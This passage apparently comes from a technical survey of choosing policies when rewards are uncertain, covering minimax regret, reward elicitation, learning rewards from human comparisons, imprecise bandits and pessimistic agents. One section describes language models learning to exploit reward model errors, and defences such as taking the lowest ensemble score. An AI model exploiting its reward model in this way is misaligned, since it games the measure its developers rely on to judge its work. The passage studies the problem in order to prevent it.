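Grand-Clément also discusses Pareto optimality, which rules out a policy only if another is at least as good under every candidate reward function and better under at least one. In this example every value of x is Pareto optimal, so the criterion doesn't help the machine choose.

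These calculations assume that the machine never observes its rewards. If it did, it would learn which function was correct after one step and could collect a reward at every later step, for an expected total of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. This advantage disappears if the set is convex, because the set then also contains the average of r₁ and r₂. That function gives 0.5 for either action, so no policy can get a total reward above 5 under it.

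Uncertainty about the transition probabilities is harder to handle because it also affects f. Grand-Clément shows that when rewards and transitions are both uncertain, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known fast method works in general.

### Asking the user

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, adapted minimax regret to uncertain rewards and combined it with questions to the user, so that users would not have to specify a whole reward function. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, and may also confuse a state's immediate reward with its usefulness for reaching other states.

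Their method starts with a lower and an upper bound on each reward, so the set contains infinitely many reward functions. It finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a short list of these functions, then searches the whole set for the function under which that policy has the most regret. It adds this function to the list and repeats until the search finds no function that gives the policy more regret than those already listed. The search takes most of the computing time.

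The program then asks the user whether a particular reward is at least b, the midpoint of its bounds. Either answer halves the interval. To choose which reward to ask about, the program takes each state and action and multiplies the width of the reward's interval by how often the current policy takes that action in that state. It does the same for the policy that would be best under the worst-case reward function, then asks about the reward with the largest result.

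Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. On average, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. The intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width, because most of the remaining uncertainty made no difference to the best policy. Always choosing the widest interval for the next question reduced the total width to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. In a second test, the program allocated computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action. In a version that planned for the worst case instead of minimizing regret, the questions covered 68% of the combinations.

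Asking a user whether a reward is at least b assumes that she has a numerical scale. Regan and Boutilier note that the program could instead ask her to choose between a sure outcome and a lottery, like the lottery that placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. If every lottery has the same two prizes, the program can give those prizes the same values under every reward function in the set. These values set the unit in which regret is measured, so a program that stops at some acceptable level of regret still depends on the choice of scale. A program that asks questions until regret reaches zero does not, because zero regret means that the policy is best under every remaining reward function.

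Later work extended minimax regret to uncertain transitions. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) mention Ahmed and colleagues' 2013 exact method and 2021 approximations by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes. Their own method prepares several policies in advance and selects one when the true situation becomes known. For example, a rescue team could train for a few possible layouts of a disaster area, then choose a plan after inspecting the site. Preparing two policies instead of one gave the largest reduction in regret, often bringing it close to zero.

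Lutz and colleagues prove that finding even one such policy is NP-hard when the policy must choose a definite action in each state. The linear program for left and right avoids this difficulty because it allows random choices and takes the transitions as known. Preparing several policies also helps only if someone can find out which situation is real before the machine acts, which is realistic when the question is whether a road is blocked, but less so when it is what a person values.

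### What human comparisons leave open

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from comparisons. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. A common assumption, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/β)),

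where a larger β means noisier choices, as in the Off-Switch Game.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer would leave all the predictions unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal the added constant. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, a different constant could be added for each prompt without changing the predictions.

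The unit of reward depends on the assumption about noise. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, A's reward is 1 higher than B's with β = 1 and 2 higher with β = 2, and the model fits the choices equally well either way. Setting β to 1 for every reward model gives them a common unit, but that unit measures how consistently people choose. A careful person who prefers A 88% of the time will seem to care twice as much about the difference as a hurried person who prefers A 73% of the time, even if it matters equally to both. If a person always prefers A, the comparisons put no upper limit on the difference.

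### Taking the lowest score

A language model trained to get high scores from a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. One defence is to train several reward models and use the lowest score that any of them gives an answer. This is Γ-maximin with the reward models as members, so it depends on the constants that comparisons leave open. Suppose two reward models score three answers to a prompt:

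| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest score | Lowest after adding 4 to model 2 | Lowest after subtracting 3 from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 1 | 1 | **5** | −2 |
| Detailed | 3 | 2 | **2** | 3 | −1 |
| Hedged | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

All three versions of model 2 make the same predictions about human choices, but each leads to a different answer. After the addition, model 2's scores are never below model 1's, so the rule uses only model 1's scores. After the subtraction, it uses only model 2's.

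Averaging the two models' scores avoids this problem, because adding a constant to one model's scores raises every answer's average by the same amount. The short answer wins with an average of 3, against 2.5 for each of the others. But the result depends on the units of each model's scores, and tripling model 2's scores makes the hedged answer win. Minimax regret chooses the detailed answer whatever constants are added, but it also switches to the hedged answer after that tripling.

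Developers could set the constants by choosing a reference answer and shifting each model's scores so that this answer gets 0. Any answer that some model scores below the reference then has a negative lowest score, so the rule keeps the reference unless another answer is at least as good according to every model. In the example, whichever answer is the reference wins. This caution is reasonable if there is an independent reason to favor the reference, for instance that the language model would have written it before the extra training. Rescaling a model can't make the rule reject the reference, but it can affect which answer replaces it when several are better under every model.

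*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models trained to imitate a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges. The tests were run both with correct labels and with a quarter of the labels wrong. When a program sampled many answers and kept the one with the best score, cautious ways of combining the five scores, such as taking the lowest, almost eliminated the exploitation of reward model errors and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the same methods reduced this exploitation, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model prevented it.

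In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, but even these didn't stop language models from exploiting errors that all the members shared, which taking the lowest score can't correct. They also dealt with the open constant by training each reward model to keep the sum of its scores for a pair of answers close to zero.

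### Imprecise bandits

In each round of a bandit problem, a learner chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees the result. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives each arm a credal set over outcomes instead of a single distribution. The learner knows how much reward each outcome brings but has to discover the credal sets. In each round, an adversary may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set.

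In one of Kosoy's examples, a city controls the traffic lights at two intersections. People from one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema, and the reward is minus the total time drivers spend at red lights. The average number of these trips is constant, so the city can learn it. The split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and the city cannot reliably predict it. A setting that favors the road to the beach does worst when everyone goes to the cinema.

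Regret has a different meaning here from the one in minimax regret. After N rounds it is

N × V* − the expected total reward,

where V* is the highest lower expectation that the city could get from any setting if it knew the credal sets. Kosoy proves that, in this example, an algorithm can keep regret to about √N, apart from logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is then about a tenth as large. The standard is modest, since the city only has to match what it could have guaranteed. If most people happened to go to the beach every day, the city would not have to take advantage of this.

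In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) ask when a computer can run such a learner in a reasonable time. "Robust bandits" is a newer name for imprecise bandits. They find a fast algorithm for a case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy.

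The algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, and chooses the arm with the best worst case inside this region. The region starts small, so the learner is optimistic about what the adversary can do. The learner earns roughly what it expected as long as the average outcome stays inside the region, and enlarges the region when the average falls outside, which it needs to do only a few times. A simple version that checks at fixed intervals has regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds, and a version that checks after every round reduces this to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

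Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, make the problem NP-hard. A simplex is the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and it is the natural shape when the outcome is one of several separate events. In another case, finding the best arm is easy once the learner knows the true hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis is still hard.

The learner knows the reward function in both papers, so neither result applies directly to a machine that is unsure of its reward. A designer might include the human's utility function in the outcome, so that a known function scores each combination of an event and a utility function. To write down this known function, the designer would have to choose k, which sets how the units of different utility functions compare. The learner would also have to observe the human's utility function after each round, because these algorithms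 rely on the observed outcome.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that uses sets of hypotheses and ranks policies by their worst case. It also changes how an agent updates, in order to avoid the inconsistency that led the Γ-maximin agent to pay not to hear an answer. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of the set as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. The member values a plan with payoff f at

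λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

When the agent observes something, the offset takes in the value that the plan would have had if the agent had observed something else.

Take the earlier bet on a fair coin and the unrelated event whose probability, y, could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet is worth 4y − 1 after "match" and 3 − 4y after "no match". Suppose that the agent planned to bet after either answer and then hears "match". It compares two totals:

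bet: ½ × (4y − 1) + ½ × (3 − 4y) = 1

refuse: 0 + ½ × (3 − 4y).

The lowest value of betting is 1 and the lowest value of refusing is −0.5, so the agent bets as planned and would not pay to avoid the answer. An ordinary Γ-maximin agent would drop the second term from both lines and refuse. Critics of resolute choice may object that an agent shouldn't consider what would have happened after an answer it now knows it didn't get.

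Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. In one test, the first of two arms gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with an even prior would have chosen the second arm too.

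They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that holds $1. The closed box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, and it succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, so the test gives no evidence about the value of sets.

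The most informative test has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with one:

| World | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
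|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% likely to be risky | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% likely to be risky | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% likely to be risky | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% likely to be safe | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 99% likely to be safe | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such choices.

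The disaster happens only if the Bayesian's prior is very confident that the world isn't risky. The regret figures imply that the trap goes off about 1% of the time, for an average loss of 10 per choice. A Bayesian that knew which arm gave a reward more often would therefore avoid that arm whenever the probability of a risky world was above 4%. The table doesn't include a Bayesian with a moderate prior, such as one half, which would probably have been cautious too.

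In all these tests the agent knows what each outcome is worth. Every hypothesis puts the loss of 1,000 and the reward of 1 on the same scale, so the worst case doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of units. The experiments are evidence about caution when the agent is uncertain about its environment, but they don't show what it should do when it doesn't know how bad an outcome is.

### AIXI and pessimistic agents

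AIXI is an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It combines the predictions of a vast class of programs, giving simpler ones more weight, and chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets the agent pursue any continuous utility function over its history instead of reward.

Some of the programs stop making predictions at some point, so their probabilities for what happens next can add up to less than 1. Suppose that a program gives a probability of 0.3 to an event with utility 10 and 0.5 to an event with utility 4, and these are the only possible events. Many researchers treat the missing 0.2 as the agent's chance of dying, in which case someone has to decide what utility death has. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance. The 0.2 could then belong to either event, which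 gives a credal set with expected utilities from

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

The Choquet integral, a form of averaging for probabilities that don't add up to 1, gives the lowest of these values, 5.8. When the agent's rewards are never negative and can be zero, this method gives the same result as AIXI's usual formula, because the worst possible outcome is an endless series of zeros. Wyeth and Hutter admit that treating the gap as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. The agent could instead rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, which would give 6.25 in the example. Either way, the designer supplies the utility function, so the proposal doesn't help an agent that is unsure of its own.

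Cohen and Hutter (2020) proposed a pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent keeps a Bayesian posterior over models of the world and selects the most probable models, in order, until their total probability passes a threshold. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. For example, with posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and a threshold of 0.95, it would consider the first three models. Raising the threshold makes the agent more cautious.

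An agent this cautious would rarely explore, so it can hand control to a human mentor and learn from what the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less often. Under an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is also very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

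This agent is uncertain about rewards in the sense that its models can differ on which actions will produce them. But all the models predict the same numerical signal, which the agent receives at each step, so their worst cases are comparable. If the signal is a poor measure of what people want, considering more models of how the world produces it won't correct that.
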